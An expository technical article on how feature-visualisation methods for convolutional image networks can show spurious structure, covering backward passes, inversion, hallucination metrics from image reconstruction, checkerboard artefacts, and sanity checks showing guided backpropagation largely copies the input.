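# Spurious structure in feature visualisations of convolutional networks, and how it can be bounded

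## How the features of a convolutional network are turned into pictures

Feature visualisation techniques turn the internal responses of an image-recognition network into pictures. Researchers have applied them to modern networks since about 2013, hoping to see what a given part of a network responds to, or how much of an image survives at a given depth. The computation that produces the pictures can add edges, textures and shapes of its own, which a viewer may mistake for something in the image or the network. How much it can add depends on what it does with the network's layers.

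### The layers

A convolutional network takes in an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and passes them through a stack of layers. The basic operation is convolution, in which a small array of weights, called a kernel or filter, slides over a grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. If the input has several grids, the filter has a separate array of weights for each, and the layer sums the results. Each filter therefore produces one new grid, called a *channel*, which holds the filter's responses at all positions. A layer with 256 filters has 256 channels, and together their responses are the layer's *features*.

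The filter can skip positions as it moves across the input, and the distance between one stop and the next is the *stride*. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the output width as (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1, for an input of width i, a kernel of width k, a border of p zeros and a stride of s. A 3×3 kernel on a 5×5 image with a border of one zero thus produces a 5×5 channel at stride 1 and a 3×3 channel at stride 2. Stride 2 can also be thought of as convolving at every position and then discarding every second result in each direction.

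A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, usually follows the convolution and replaces each number x with max(x, 0). For any one image, this amounts to applying a mask that leaves some numbers unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Some networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest number in each small window.

A response deep in the network depends on a limited patch of pixels, its *receptive field*. After two 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, the patch is 5×5 pixels; if the first has stride 2, it is 7×7. The field grows with depth and can cover the whole image in the last layers.

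Most networks also contain normalisation layers, which keep the numbers in a workable range. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, fit the common types into one scheme. Every type subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a scale and an offset that the network has learned for each channel. The types differ only in the set of numbers that supplies the mean and the deviation. Batch normalisation takes one channel across all positions and all images of a training batch, while layer normalisation takes all channels of a single image. Instance normalisation takes one channel of one image. Group normalisation takes a group of channels of one image, and with one channel per group it becomes instance normalisation. That last case, per-channel normalisation, will matter most. For a single plane v it reads

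GN(v) = scale · (v − mean) / √(variance + ε) + offset

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring ε, and with scale 1 and offset 0, the plane (0, 0, 4, 4) becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). So does (0, 0, 8, 8), and so does (10, 10, 14, 14): the operation discards the plane's overall brightness and contrast and puts the learned offset and scale in their place. A completely flat plane comes out flat, at the value of the offset.

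Normalisation can widen the receptive field, however small the filters are. When a layer normalises with a mean over a whole plane, each normalised number depends on every position in that plane. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) calls this "side-channel spatial communication" in its subtitle. Batch normalisation does not have this effect after training because, as Wu and He point out, the network then uses means and variances from the training set. These do not depend on the image being processed, so the layer reduces to a fixed scale and shift.

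### The way back to the pixels

Drawing a channel's response as an image requires carrying it from the channel's coarse grid back to the pixels, usually with derivatives. The *Jacobian* J of a stretch of network is the matrix of its derivatives. Row q lists the rate at which output q changes with each input. Multiplying by J carries a small change in the input forward to the output. Multiplying by the transpose Jᵀ carries a signal from the output back to the input, and this is the *backward pass*. It starts from a signal placed on the channel, called the *seed*.

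A toy network with two layers illustrates the steps. Its input is an image of four pixels in a row, x = (3, 1, 2, 5). The first layer subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour and gets (−2, 1, 3). The ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 3), so its mask is off, on, on. The second layer adds neighbouring pairs to give the channel's response, h = (1, 4).

If C₁ and C₂ are the two convolutions written as matrices, and M is the mask written as a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, then J = C₂ M C₁, and the transpose reverses the order:

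Jᵀ = C₁ᵀ M C₂ᵀ

Now let the response h = (1, 4) itself be the seed. C₂ᵀ adds each number back to the positions it was computed from, which gives (1, 1 + 4, 4) = (1, 5, 4). The mask sets the first entry to zero, leaving (0, 5, 4). C₁ᵀ then adds each remaining number to the right-hand pixel of its pair and subtracts it from the left-hand pixel, which gives the picture (0, −5, 1, 4).

The result does not resemble (3, 1, 2, 5), and it need not, because a transpose is not an inverse. Dumoulin and Visin stress that a transposed convolution recovers the shape of the original grid but not its contents, and they advise against the common name "deconvolution" because in mathematics that word means a true inverse. The result is zero at the first pixel because the only path from that pixel runs through a ReLU that is off for this image. A small change to the pixel therefore has no effect, even though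 the pixel lies in the receptive field of the first response.

The same rules apply to real networks, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) sets them out layer by layer. In the backward pass, a convolution becomes a convolution with the flipped kernel, a ReLU applies the mask from the forward pass, and max-pooling sends the signal to whichever position held the maximum. If the forward convolution had a stride of s, the backward one first inserts s − 1 zeros between neighbouring values, which can leave a regular grid in the picture.

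The choice of h as the seed has a precise meaning. Call half the channel's squared norm its energy, Φ(x) = ½ Σ h_q(x)², with the sum over all positions q. Then

∇Φ = Σ h_q ∇h_q (by the chain rule)

= Jᵀh (because row q of J is ∇h_q)

So the backward pass that starts from the channel's own response yields the gradient of the channel's energy with respect to the image. In the toy network, the energy near this image is ½[(x₃ − x₂)² + (x₄ − x₂)²], and differentiating it gives (0, −5, 1, 4) again. Shu (2026) proves this identity for whole networks in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, the later version of a preprint whose first version made stronger claims. The identity holds for responses of either sign, except where a ReLU's input is exactly zero. No derivative exists there, so the software follows a convention.

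The *energy gradient* is thus well defined. It is the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the channel's total squared response fastest. Reading it as a view of the scene is an interpretation that does not follow from the identity.

### Four kinds of picture

Researchers use the term "feature visualisation" loosely. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reserve it for generated examples of what a part of a network responds to. They use "attribution" for identifying which part of a given image caused a response, though they acknowledge that this has also been called feature visualisation. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, sorted the methods into three classes: those that modify the input and observe the response, "deconvolutional" methods that run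 backwards through the network, and "input reconstruction". The last class includes both pictures made without any input image and attempts to recover one. This grouping is too coarse for studying spurious structure, and dividing the methods into four families by starting point works better.

*Activation maximisation* starts from random noise. It has no input image at all. One picks a response f, for instance one unit or the sum over a channel, and changes the picture x step by step in the direction that increases it:

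x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

where η is the step size. The output is an image to which the chosen unit or channel responds strongly. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, who run a thousand such steps on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, credit the idea to Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Simonyan and colleagues brought it to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They maximised a class score minus a penalty on the squared norm of the image, began from an all-zero image and not from noise, and added the mean training image to the result. So even in this early case part of what a viewer sees had another source than the class score. Almost all later work adds a stronger *image prior*, some device that pushes the picture towards looking natural.

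*Inversion by optimisation* starts from the features of a real image x₀ and looks for a picture x with the same features. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²

plus terms for the image prior, where Φ(x) now stands for all the features of a layer and no longer for an energy. The pixels of x₀ do not enter the search; only its features do. If several images share those features, as they will whenever the layer has discarded something, the search may end at any of them, and the prior helps decide which. The approach is older than modern networks: *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) traces it to Linden and Kindermann in 1989.

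*Back-projection* also starts from a real image, but it passes a signal back down through the layers once, without a search. Zeiler and Fergus (2014) introduced it for large convolutional networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, under the name DeconvNet. They ran an image through the network, kept one activation in the layer of interest, and set all the others to zero. Then, layer by layer down to the pixels, they put values back where max-pooling had found its maxima, applied a ReLU, and convolved with the transposed filters.

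This is nearly the same as the backward pass, but it treats the ReLU differently. The true derivative keeps the signal where the *forward* value was positive, whereas the DeconvNet keeps it where the *backward* signal is positive. Grün and colleagues compare these with a third method, guided backpropagation, which requires both to be positive. In the toy network, the backward signal reaching the ReLU was (1, 5, 4). All three numbers are positive, so the DeconvNet keeps them all and the picture becomes (−1, −4, 1, 4). The first pixel now has a nonzero value, although no small change to it would affect the channel. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the forward mask, but rejected it because the pictures were much less clear. Clarity is a reasonable basis for choosing a display, but a poor reason to trust what it shows.

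The energy gradient belongs to this family, with the whole response of a channel as the seed instead of a single activation. It is also related to the optimisers through caricaturisation, a variant that Mahendran and Vedaldi describe. Caricaturisation starts from an existing image and exaggerates whatever already excites the layer, by increasing the inner product between the picture's features and the positive part of the original ones. If the prior is omitted and the features are restricted to one channel after a ReLU, the first step of caricaturisation follows the energy gradient exactly. Shu starts from the same seed but inserts a per-channel normalisation between the stages of the backward pass, with scales and offsets that he trains, so the result is generally no longer the energy gradient.

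*Learned decoders*, like inversion, start from features, which they turn into images using a second network trained for the task. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) applies this method to AlexNet, a classifier with five convolutional layers. Such a decoder learns its own filters, whereas the DeconvNet reuses the transposed filters of the network under study, a contrast drawn in the survey *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018). Training minimises the squared difference between the decoder's output and the original image, averaged over many images. The best possible decoder under this criterion outputs the average of all natural images that could have produced the given features, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the "expected pre-image". This average is blurry where the features do not fully determine the image.

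Inversion by optimisation looks for a picture whose features match those of the original, while the decoder is trained to get the pixels right on average. Dosovitskiy and Brox compared the two on the higher layers of AlexNet and found that their decoder's pictures were blurred but kept the colours and rough layout. Inversion gave sharper pictures but lost the colours and positions of objects, so sharpness does not show that a picture is close to the original.

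Researchers mostly use two scores to measure how close a picture is to the original. SSIM, the structural similarity index of Wang and colleagues (2004), compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern, and higher is better. LPIPS (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measures how far apart two images are in the features of a trained network, and lower is better. Both scores need a second image for comparison. Back-projection always has one, and inversion and decoding have one when the features come from a real image, but not when the feature vector is made up, as Dosovitskiy and Brox also tried. Activation maximisation never has one, so its pictures cannot be directly faulted for showing structure that was absent from the input.

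## What it means for a picture to show structure that is not there

Anyone who says that a picture shows structure that is not there has to say what the structure is missing from. Suppose a network classifies a photograph of a dog in front of a fence, and a picture made for one of its channels contains an edge. The photograph may have no such edge, or it may have one that had no effect on the channel. The features may not determine whether there is an edge, so that the method had to fill one in. Or the values behind the picture may be almost uniform, and the edge is visible only because the software stretched the contrast. All four cases can be called "hallucination", but each needs its own check, and a picture can pass one check and fail another.

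### Four claims and what to compare the picture with

Let x be the input, h the channel's response to it, and V the picture as an array of numbers, before anyone displays it.

*Input-absent* structure is a pattern in V that has no counterpart at the same place in the input x. Since V and x differ in nearly every pixel, we also need a rule for what counts as a pattern. An edge detector supplies one, and the input-absent structure is then the set of edges in V that x lacks. *CHEM* (Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on measuring hallucination in image processing, describes an earlier "Hallucination Score" of this sort. The score applies to explanation masks, which mark the parts of an image that a classifier relied on, and divides the number of edges found only in the explanation by the number of edges in the input.

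*Channel-absent* structure is in the input, but the channel's response does not depend on it. We can test for this by removing the pattern from the photograph, running the network again and checking whether h changes. If removing a fence leaves h unchanged, a fence in the channel's picture is channel-absent.

Whether a channel responds to part of an image can depend on the size of the edit used to test it. In the toy network described earlier, with x = (3, 1, 2, 5) and h = (1, 4), small changes to the first pixel have no effect because the ReLU it feeds is off. But setting that pixel to 0 makes the first difference 1 − 0 = 1, which switches the ReLU on and changes h to (2, 4). The derivative with respect to the first pixel is therefore zero, even though removing the pixel changes the channel's output. A claim that a channel "never responded" to an object should state which test was used and,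 if the object was erased, what replaced it, since a grey patch has edges of its own.

*Filled-in* structure is a pattern that the features do not determine. When a method produces a picture V from the features F(x) of an image x, a pattern in V is filled in if V has the same features as x and some other image with those features lacks the pattern. Real methods match features only approximately, so "same" needs a tolerance. The definition also depends on which images are allowed. Nearly every detail is filled in if any array of pixels qualifies, but allowing only natural photographs leaves fewer alternatives.

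*Display-made* structure is introduced when V is displayed on a screen. Software commonly stretches an array so that its smallest number becomes black and its largest white. A pattern is display-made if it is visible after such a step but invisible when V is shown on a fixed scale, chosen in advance and shared by all the pictures being compared. An array with values between 0.4999 and 0.5001 looks uniformly grey on a scale from 0 to 1, but stretching gives it as much contrast as a photograph. Thresholding can also create outlines, because it turns a smooth gradient into a black region and a white region with a sharp border.

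The table applies the four definitions to some awkward cases.

| Picture | Input-absent? | Channel-absent? | Filled in? | Display-made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid texture over the dog, in an energy gradient | Yes | No | No | No, though stretching can make it bolder |
| Fence edge, drawn for a channel that responded only to the ear | No | Yes | Yes, if the method starts from this channel alone and matches its response | No |
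| Plausible fur from a generator that matches the features | Only if the guess is wrong | Only an edit to the input can tell | Yes, if the features leave the fur open | No |
| Faint noise stretched to full contrast | Only on the screen | No | No | Yes |

The grid is the least obvious of these. The photograph contains no grid, so the picture is wrong as a view of the dog. It is still accurate about the channel, because the energy gradient is an exact derivative. Changing a pixel on the grid does change the channel's energy faster than changing its neighbour off the grid, as one could confirm by nudging each in turn. The method did not fill anything in either. The gradient is not a candidate for the input, and passing it through the network would not generally reproduce the dog's features.

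The fence is the opposite case, because it matches the photograph but misleads the viewer about the channel. The fur differs from both because it may well be correct. A generator trained on photographs adds fur because dogs have fur, and the fur it adds may match this dog's coat exactly. We still call the fur "filled in" because the method had no evidence for it in the features, and the term applies whether or not the pattern is accurate.

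When a picture's features exactly match those of x, any pattern in the picture that x lacks is filled in, because x has the same features without the pattern. For such a picture, channel-absent structure is also filled in when F is the response of that one channel. The photograph with the fence erased, for example, gives the same response. The converses are false. A filled-in pattern may happen to be in x, so it need not be input-absent. Nor must it be channel-absent. If a channel responds only to the sum of two pixels, erasing either pixel changes the response (unless that pixel is already zero), so neither is channel-absent. But (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give the response 4, so if a picture shows the left pixel as brighter, that difference is filled in.

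### Why a perfect copy can mislead

A procedure that returned the input photograph for every channel would have an SSIM of 1, an LPIPS of 0 and no edges that the input lacks. It would still be useless, because the ear channel and the fence channel would get the same picture, and a viewer who trusted it would conclude that the ear channel had responded to the fence. In the toy network, a copy of the input has a bright first pixel, although the channel is locally insensitive to that pixel. The energy gradient is correctly blank there.

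Shu trains his corrector so that a weighted sum of channel pictures comes as close as possible to the input. In the first version of his preprint, he reports that every individual channel in the deepest stage yields a "visually complete, globally-supported rendering of the full input scene", and he takes this as evidence about the channels. He may be right, but a procedure that draws the scene regardless of what the channel holds would also produce such pictures, and measuring how close they are to the input can't distinguish between these explanations. The way to distinguish them is to alter the channel's response, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the picture changes with it.

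### How image reconstruction defines hallucination

Researchers who reconstruct images from incomplete measurements have tried hardest to give the word a precise meaning. In medical scanning the stakes are plain, since a false structure can lead to a false diagnosis. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, start from a scanner that records

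g = Hθ + n

where θ is the true image written as a list of pixel values, H is a known matrix that describes the scanner, and n is noise. To save time, a scanner may record fewer numbers than the image has pixels. Many images then fit the data, and the reconstruction method needs a prior to choose among them.

The definition splits every image into a measurable part, which the data can determine stably, and a null part, made up of patterns that H either maps to zero or shrinks so much that noise would swamp them. H scales each of a set of basic patterns by a factor called a singular value, and a threshold on these values separates the two parts. A truncated pseudoinverse can estimate the measurable part of the true image directly from the data, with no prior, by undoing H on the patterns whose singular values exceed the threshold and leaving out the others.

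Bhadra and colleagues then define two "hallucination maps" for a reconstruction θ̂. The measurement-space map is the measurable part of θ̂ minus the pseudoinverse estimate. It shows where the reconstruction departs from the measured data, and it can be computed without the true image. The null-space map is the null part of θ̂ minus the null part of the true image, set to zero at every pixel where the null part of θ̂ is zero. It shows errors introduced by the prior, and computing it requires the true image.

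For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner records only their sum, without noise. If the true image is (3, 1), the measurement is 4. The pseudoinverse spreads the 4 evenly and gives (2, 2), the measurable part of the image. The remainder, (1, −1), is the null part, which sums to zero and so does not affect the measurement. If a method returns (4, 0), the sum is correct, so the measurement-space map is zero. But the null part of (4, 0) is (2, −2), which is one unit too large in magnitude in each pixel, so the null-space map is (1, −1).

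If the method had returned (3, 1), both maps would have been zero, even though the data gave no reason to prefer (3, 1) to (4, 0). The null-space map therefore shows only wrong guesses, not all filled-in structure. Both maps are also blank for the answer (2, 2), even though it has lost the difference between the pixels. Bhadra and colleagues intend this, since the pseudoinverse uses no prior, and they note that such an image can still contain artefacts. But the almost identical answer (2.01, 1.99) has a null part of (0.01, −0.01) and hence a map of (−0.99, 0.99), nearly as large as the one for (4, 0). The map therefore includes detail that a method has smoothed away as well as detail that it has invented.

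Both kinds appeared in their simulations of an MRI scanner that recorded a third of the usual data. They compared a U-Net, a neural network trained on 2,500 scans of adult brains, with two methods that use no training images. One penalises total variation, which favours smooth regions with few edges, and the other, the "deep image prior", fits an untrained network to the data. On 69 further adult scans, these two methods blurred fine structures, and the maps marked where. On 69 scans of children with epilepsy, taken on a different machine, one U-Net image contained distinct false structures that the other two methods did not produce. In the regions that each method's map flagged, the median SSIM on adults was 0.84 for the U-Net, 0.71 for total variation and 0.73 for the deep image prior. On children the U-Net lost its advantage, and the figures were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.76.

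In one adult example, all three methods also produced the same false structure, but the null-space map did not show it. The structure came from a phase error that the experimenters had added to the measurements. By their definition, false structure is a hallucination only if the prior caused it, so this did not qualify. The grid over the dog would not qualify either, since no prior produced it.

The way Bhadra and colleagues display their results shows how easily a picture can mislead about the severity of errors. To find coherent regions, they equalised the histogram of each map, blurred it, kept the top 5% of values and discarded patches of fewer than 100 pixels. Because the percentile cut-off is relative to each map, an excellent reconstruction can have as much flagged area as a poor one. They present the procedure as a simple example and don't claim it is optimal. It can locate errors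 within an image, but it cannot show how severe they are.

### CHEM

Li and colleagues drop the requirement that the scanner be a known linear operator. They informally describe hallucinations as realistic textures in a prediction that are missing from the true image. Formally, given an input X, a true output Y and a network's prediction Φ(X), they surround the prediction with a set B of similar images, large enough to contain Y with probability at least 1 − α. The network hallucinates when Y falls outside B, and the degree of hallucination is the expected distance from Y to B. This formal definition does not involve realism or a prior.

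To compute this, they first express images in wavelets or shearlets, which are small ripples of different sizes, positions and orientations, so that each coefficient j measures how much of one local texture is present. For each coefficient they set an interval of radius R_j around the prediction. The Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric, or CHEM, is then the average over coefficients and test images of

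max(|predicted_j − true_j| − R_j, 0)

with a cap so that no single coefficient dominates. If the prediction is 0.5 and the radius 0.2, a true value of 0.4 contributes nothing and a true value of 0.1 contributes 0.2. So does a true value of 0.9, which means that missing texture counts as much as invented texture.

The radii are computed from separate calibration images, by a procedure that keeps the truth inside the interval about 99% of the time when α is 0.01, the value used in the experiments. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that the miss rate lies between α − 1/(N + 1) and α for N calibration images, provided that these and the new image are independent draws from the same distribution. The miss rate is therefore almost the same for a good network and a bad one, and CHEM measures only how far outside the interval the truth lies when the interval misses it. A network with large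 but regular errors gets wide intervals and can score well. CHEM is therefore a useful measure of surprising error, but this differs from the ordinary meaning of hallucination.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained three networks to remove blur from telescope images of galaxies. They trained the networks on 10,000 images and tested them on 2,232 galaxies, varying the blur to see how stable each network was. Learnlets, a wavelet-like network with 21,673 parameters, had about the same mean squared error as a U-Net with 7.8 million, but a clearly lower CHEM. After a certain point in training, the U-Net's loss kept falling while its CHEM rose. The researchers rescaled each curve to its own range, so the plot shows the direction of the trade-off but not its size. Still, two networks with the same average accuracy can differ in how badly they get particular textures wrong.

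A later version of the paper compares CHEM with the null-space map of Bhadra and colleagues. For one galaxy image, Li and colleagues took the top 1% of pixels under each measure and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. The result was 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the wavelet, whereas chance would give 0.005. Even at 0.05, the two measures share only about a tenth of their top pixels. One reason is that CHEM concentrates on a few spots, while the null-space map spreads over nearly half the image. Li and colleagues concede that no ground truth for hallucinations exists, and that what counts as one depends on human perception and knowledge of the field.

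### What carries over to feature visualisation

The distinction between contradicting the data and guessing beyond it applies well to feature visualisation, which is easier in one respect because anyone who inverts the features of a photograph has the photograph, whereas a radiologist does not have the true image. A simple counterpart of the measurement-space check is to compare the network's features for the picture with its features for the photograph. If they differ, the picture contradicts its data. If they match but the picture still differs from the photograph, the difference is in something the features do not determine.

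The linear algebra transfers less well to networks. A scanner has one matrix H, and so one null space for all images, but the Jacobian of a ReLU network changes with the ReLU masks. The split into a measurable and a null part therefore holds only for small changes around one input, and a visualisation is rarely that close to the input. Bounding the size of the null part requires further assumptions.

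CHEM works without linearity but needs a true output for every input. The photograph is the obvious choice for a decoder that reconstructs photographs, but a picture of a single channel has no obvious true output. With the photograph as the target, a perfect copy of it would get the best possible score and an accurate energy gradient would get a poor one. If the energy gradient were the target instead, CHEM would measure, texture by texture, how far a modified backward pass such as Shu's departs from it.

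Neither definition covers structure that is absent from the channel. A scan is meant only to show the patient, so the image is good if it resembles the patient. But a channel's picture is meant to show what one part of a network took from an image, which may be very little.

The first version of Shu's preprint claims "Zero Structural Hallucination" in the title of a corollary, but it uses the term in an unusual sense that concerns only location. The corollary allows neighbouring pixels of the picture to differ only inside the region that the channel's active responses can reach. As Shu puts it, "every nonzero attribution lies within a genuinely active receptive field". Whether his corrected backward pass meets this condition depends on the picture's support, meaning the pixels it can occupy. A picture that meets the condition may still be wrong about everything inside the region, because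 the condition does not limit what the differences depict. In the last layers of a deep network the region can cover the entire photograph, so a picture could show a grid, a stranger's face or a second dog that is not in the photograph and still meet the condition.

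## Grid patterns and input copies produced by the backward pass

The backward pass can produce misleading visualisations in two opposite ways. In its plain form, it can add a regular grid that isn't in the photograph. With a small change to how it treats ReLUs, it produces a crisp drawing of the photograph, but the drawing stays much the same for a different class or when the network's later weights are replaced with random numbers.

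### How strides produce a grid

Take a convolution with a kernel of three weights (a, b, c) and a stride of 2, applied to a row of nine pixels. It has four outputs. Suppose that the signal reaching them in the backward pass is perfectly uniform, (1, 1, 1, 1). The backward convolution first inserts a zero between neighbours, giving (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1), and then slides the flipped kernel over this row, with two extra zeros at each end. If all three weights are 1, the pixels receive

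(1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1)

Away from the ends, the values alternate because every second pixel lies under two kernel positions and the pixels in between lie under one. With other weights a, b and c, the pixels under two positions receive a + c and those in between receive b.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, show that "uneven overlap" arises whenever the stride does not divide the kernel size. In two dimensions the row pattern and the column pattern multiply, so a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 covers some pixels four times and others once. Stacking such layers often compounds the effect and leaves patterns at several scales.

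The weights can cancel the grid or create one. At stride 2, the kernel (1, 2, 1) gives a constant value of 2 except at the ends, because its outer weights add up to its middle weight. A kernel of four weights overlaps evenly at the same stride, but (1, 2, 3, 4) still gives values that alternate between 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6. A kernel size divisible by the stride therefore prevents uneven overlap, the default cause of the grid, but does not guarantee a smooth result.

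Odena and colleagues experimented mostly on image generators, which use transposed convolutions to enlarge a small grid into a picture. Generators with transposed convolutions in the last two layers produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels. When only the last layer used one, the two-pixel pattern remained. The patterns vanished when every layer instead resized its grid and then applied an ordinary convolution. The same differences appeared in generators with random weights, so training was not the cause.

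The gradient of a convolutional layer is a transposed convolution, so the same arithmetic applies to visualisations. One of their experiments, on generative adversarial networks, supports this indirectly. In these networks, the generator learns from the gradient of a second network, the discriminator, which scores its images. A discriminator with stride 2 in its first layer led to strong two-pixel patterns in the generated images, while one with an ordinary first convolution led to very mild ones.

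The grid in an energy gradient accurately reflects the channel, but it depends on where the kernel lands, not on what the photograph shows. If the dog moves one pixel to the right, the grid stays in place, which makes it easy to recognise.

### Remedies for the grid

Activation maximisation adds one gradient after another to the same image, so a fixed grid pattern can build up. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues report that an unconstrained search fills the image with noise and high-frequency patterns that the network responds to strongly. They think strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of the cause, but say they do not fully understand it. Odena and colleagues saw a less orderly pattern alongside the checkerboard, and believe max-pooling produces the less orderly one.

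One remedy is jitter, which shifts the image by a random amount before each step. Averaging the pattern (2, 1, 2, 1, …) with a copy shifted by one pixel gives 1.5 everywhere, so the grid cancels while a pattern that moves with the image remains. Odena and colleagues tested this in DeepDream, a program that exaggerates whatever a layer responds to, and found severe artefacts when the network stayed at a fixed position and weaker ones when it moved at every step. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.

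Another remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, though this also suppresses genuine edges. A third is to rescale the gradient so that fine patterns grow more slowly. This doesn't change which images score best, but it can change which of them the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a constraint.

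These remedies suit a search with thousands of steps better than a single backward pass. Averaging the gradients of many shifted copies of a photograph would give the gradient of the channel's average energy over those shifts, which is a different quantity. If resizing replaced the transposed convolutions, the result would no longer be a derivative. Kernel sizes divisible by the stride help only if they are chosen before the network is trained.

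### Why a changed ReLU rule copies the input

The DeconvNet and guided backpropagation, which both discard negative signals during the backward pass, give much cleaner pictures than the true gradient. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) set out to explain why these pictures are cleaner and why they hardly change when the target class does.

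A small network illustrates their argument. Its input is a patch of two pixels, (3, 1), and it has two copies of each of four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The filters' responses are 4, 2, −2 and −4, so the ReLU sets the last two to zero. For each filter, the class score adds the first copy's response and subtracts the second's. The score is therefore zero for every input, so there is nothing to explain.

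The true gradient is (0, 0) because the two copies cancel. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights and keeps one copy of each filter that fired, which gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0). This vector points in nearly the same direction as the patch (cosine similarity 0.95). Swapping the signs to represent another class does not change this result. The DeconvNet ignores the forward mask and adds one copy of each of the four filters, which sum to (0, 0).

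Nie and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a dense layer, all with random Gaussian weights. The filters that fire on a patch all have a positive dot product with it. If the backward pass adds many of them with non-negative weights, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel and the sum points towards the patch. The patches then reassemble into the image, whatever the class. In the true gradient the weights have mixed signs, so the sum is noise. The DeconvNet also gives noise in this network, but adding max-pooling changes that, because max-pooling usually selects units with positive responses, and sending the signal back only to those units has much the same effect as the ReLU mask from the forward pass.

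The theorem states that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input, up to overall scale. This needs a qualification. The average of the filters that fire on a patch has a length that does not depend on the patch's brightness, so dim patches come back as strongly as bright ones. The copy preserves local patterns but amplifies dark regions. (The paper thanks Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof.)

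Small filters make the copying practical because fewer random vectors are needed for the errors to average out in a small patch. By the paper's estimate, about a thousand 3×3 filters on a colour image are enough to keep the error below 0.1. A fully connected network with even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

Trained networks do not have random weights, so Nie and colleagues also ran tests on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. For 10,000 images, they measured the distance between the pictures each method produced for two randomly chosen classes. The distance was much larger for the true gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The true gradient changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet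 pictures barely changed.

Guided backpropagation through a VGG-16 with random weights reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, but through the trained network it lost much of the background. It produced almost the same picture when only the convolutional layers had trained weights as when the whole network did. The picture therefore carries some information about what the convolutional layers filter out, but almost none about how the dense layers classify the image.

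These tests used class scores, but the same mechanism applies when the backward pass starts from a channel's response. The signal that reaches the earlier layers still has mixed signs, and discarding its negative part again favours the filters that fired.

### The weight-randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this concern into a general test. A picture meant to explain what a network has learned should change when random numbers replace the learned weights. In the cascading version, they randomised the network block by block from the output downwards. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

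They applied the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, and to small networks trained on digits and clothing. They compared the pictures before and after randomisation by SSIM, by the correlation between local edge directions, and by rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels by value. They computed the rank correlation with and without the values' signs. The true gradient changed, and so did Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their gradients. They reported no change for guided backpropagation, however much of the network they had randomised.

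Part of that result was wrong because of a bug in the code, which Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie*. The bug had kept the guided pictures identical when the early layers were randomised. Their corrected pictures still stay the same when the last layer is randomised. This fits the results of Nie and colleagues, who found that randomising the first convolutional layer of a partly trained network blurred the picture. Together, these results support the claim that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers, but not that it is insensitive to all weights.

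Multiplying the gradient by the input causes a different problem, because the input's outlines carry over into the product. Even multiplying a photograph by random numbers leaves its shapes visible, particularly when the background is zero. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the product, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high for absolute values. For signed values, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

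In a second experiment, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them with over 95% accuracy. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive values to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no useful relation between digits and labels.

Even the true gradient can act as an edge detector, as Adebayo and colleagues showed for a network that sums the outputs of one filter after a ReLU. A one-dimensional example makes this clear. Apply the kernel (2, −1) to the pixels (1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5). The responses are (1, 1, −3, 5, 5), so the ReLU is off only at the step from 1 to 5. The gradient of their sum after the ReLU is

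(2, 1, −1, 2, 1, −1)

Apart from the two end pixels, the flat dark and flat bright regions both come out as 1, and only the two pixels at the step differ. The edge is visible because the ReLU pattern changes there, even though the filter was not trained to detect edges.

### Why several other rules give the same picture

Some methods pass "relevance" scores backward instead of derivatives. The common z⁺ rule divides each unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores negative ones. Deep Taylor decomposition uses this rule, as does layer-wise relevance propagation in one of its standard settings.

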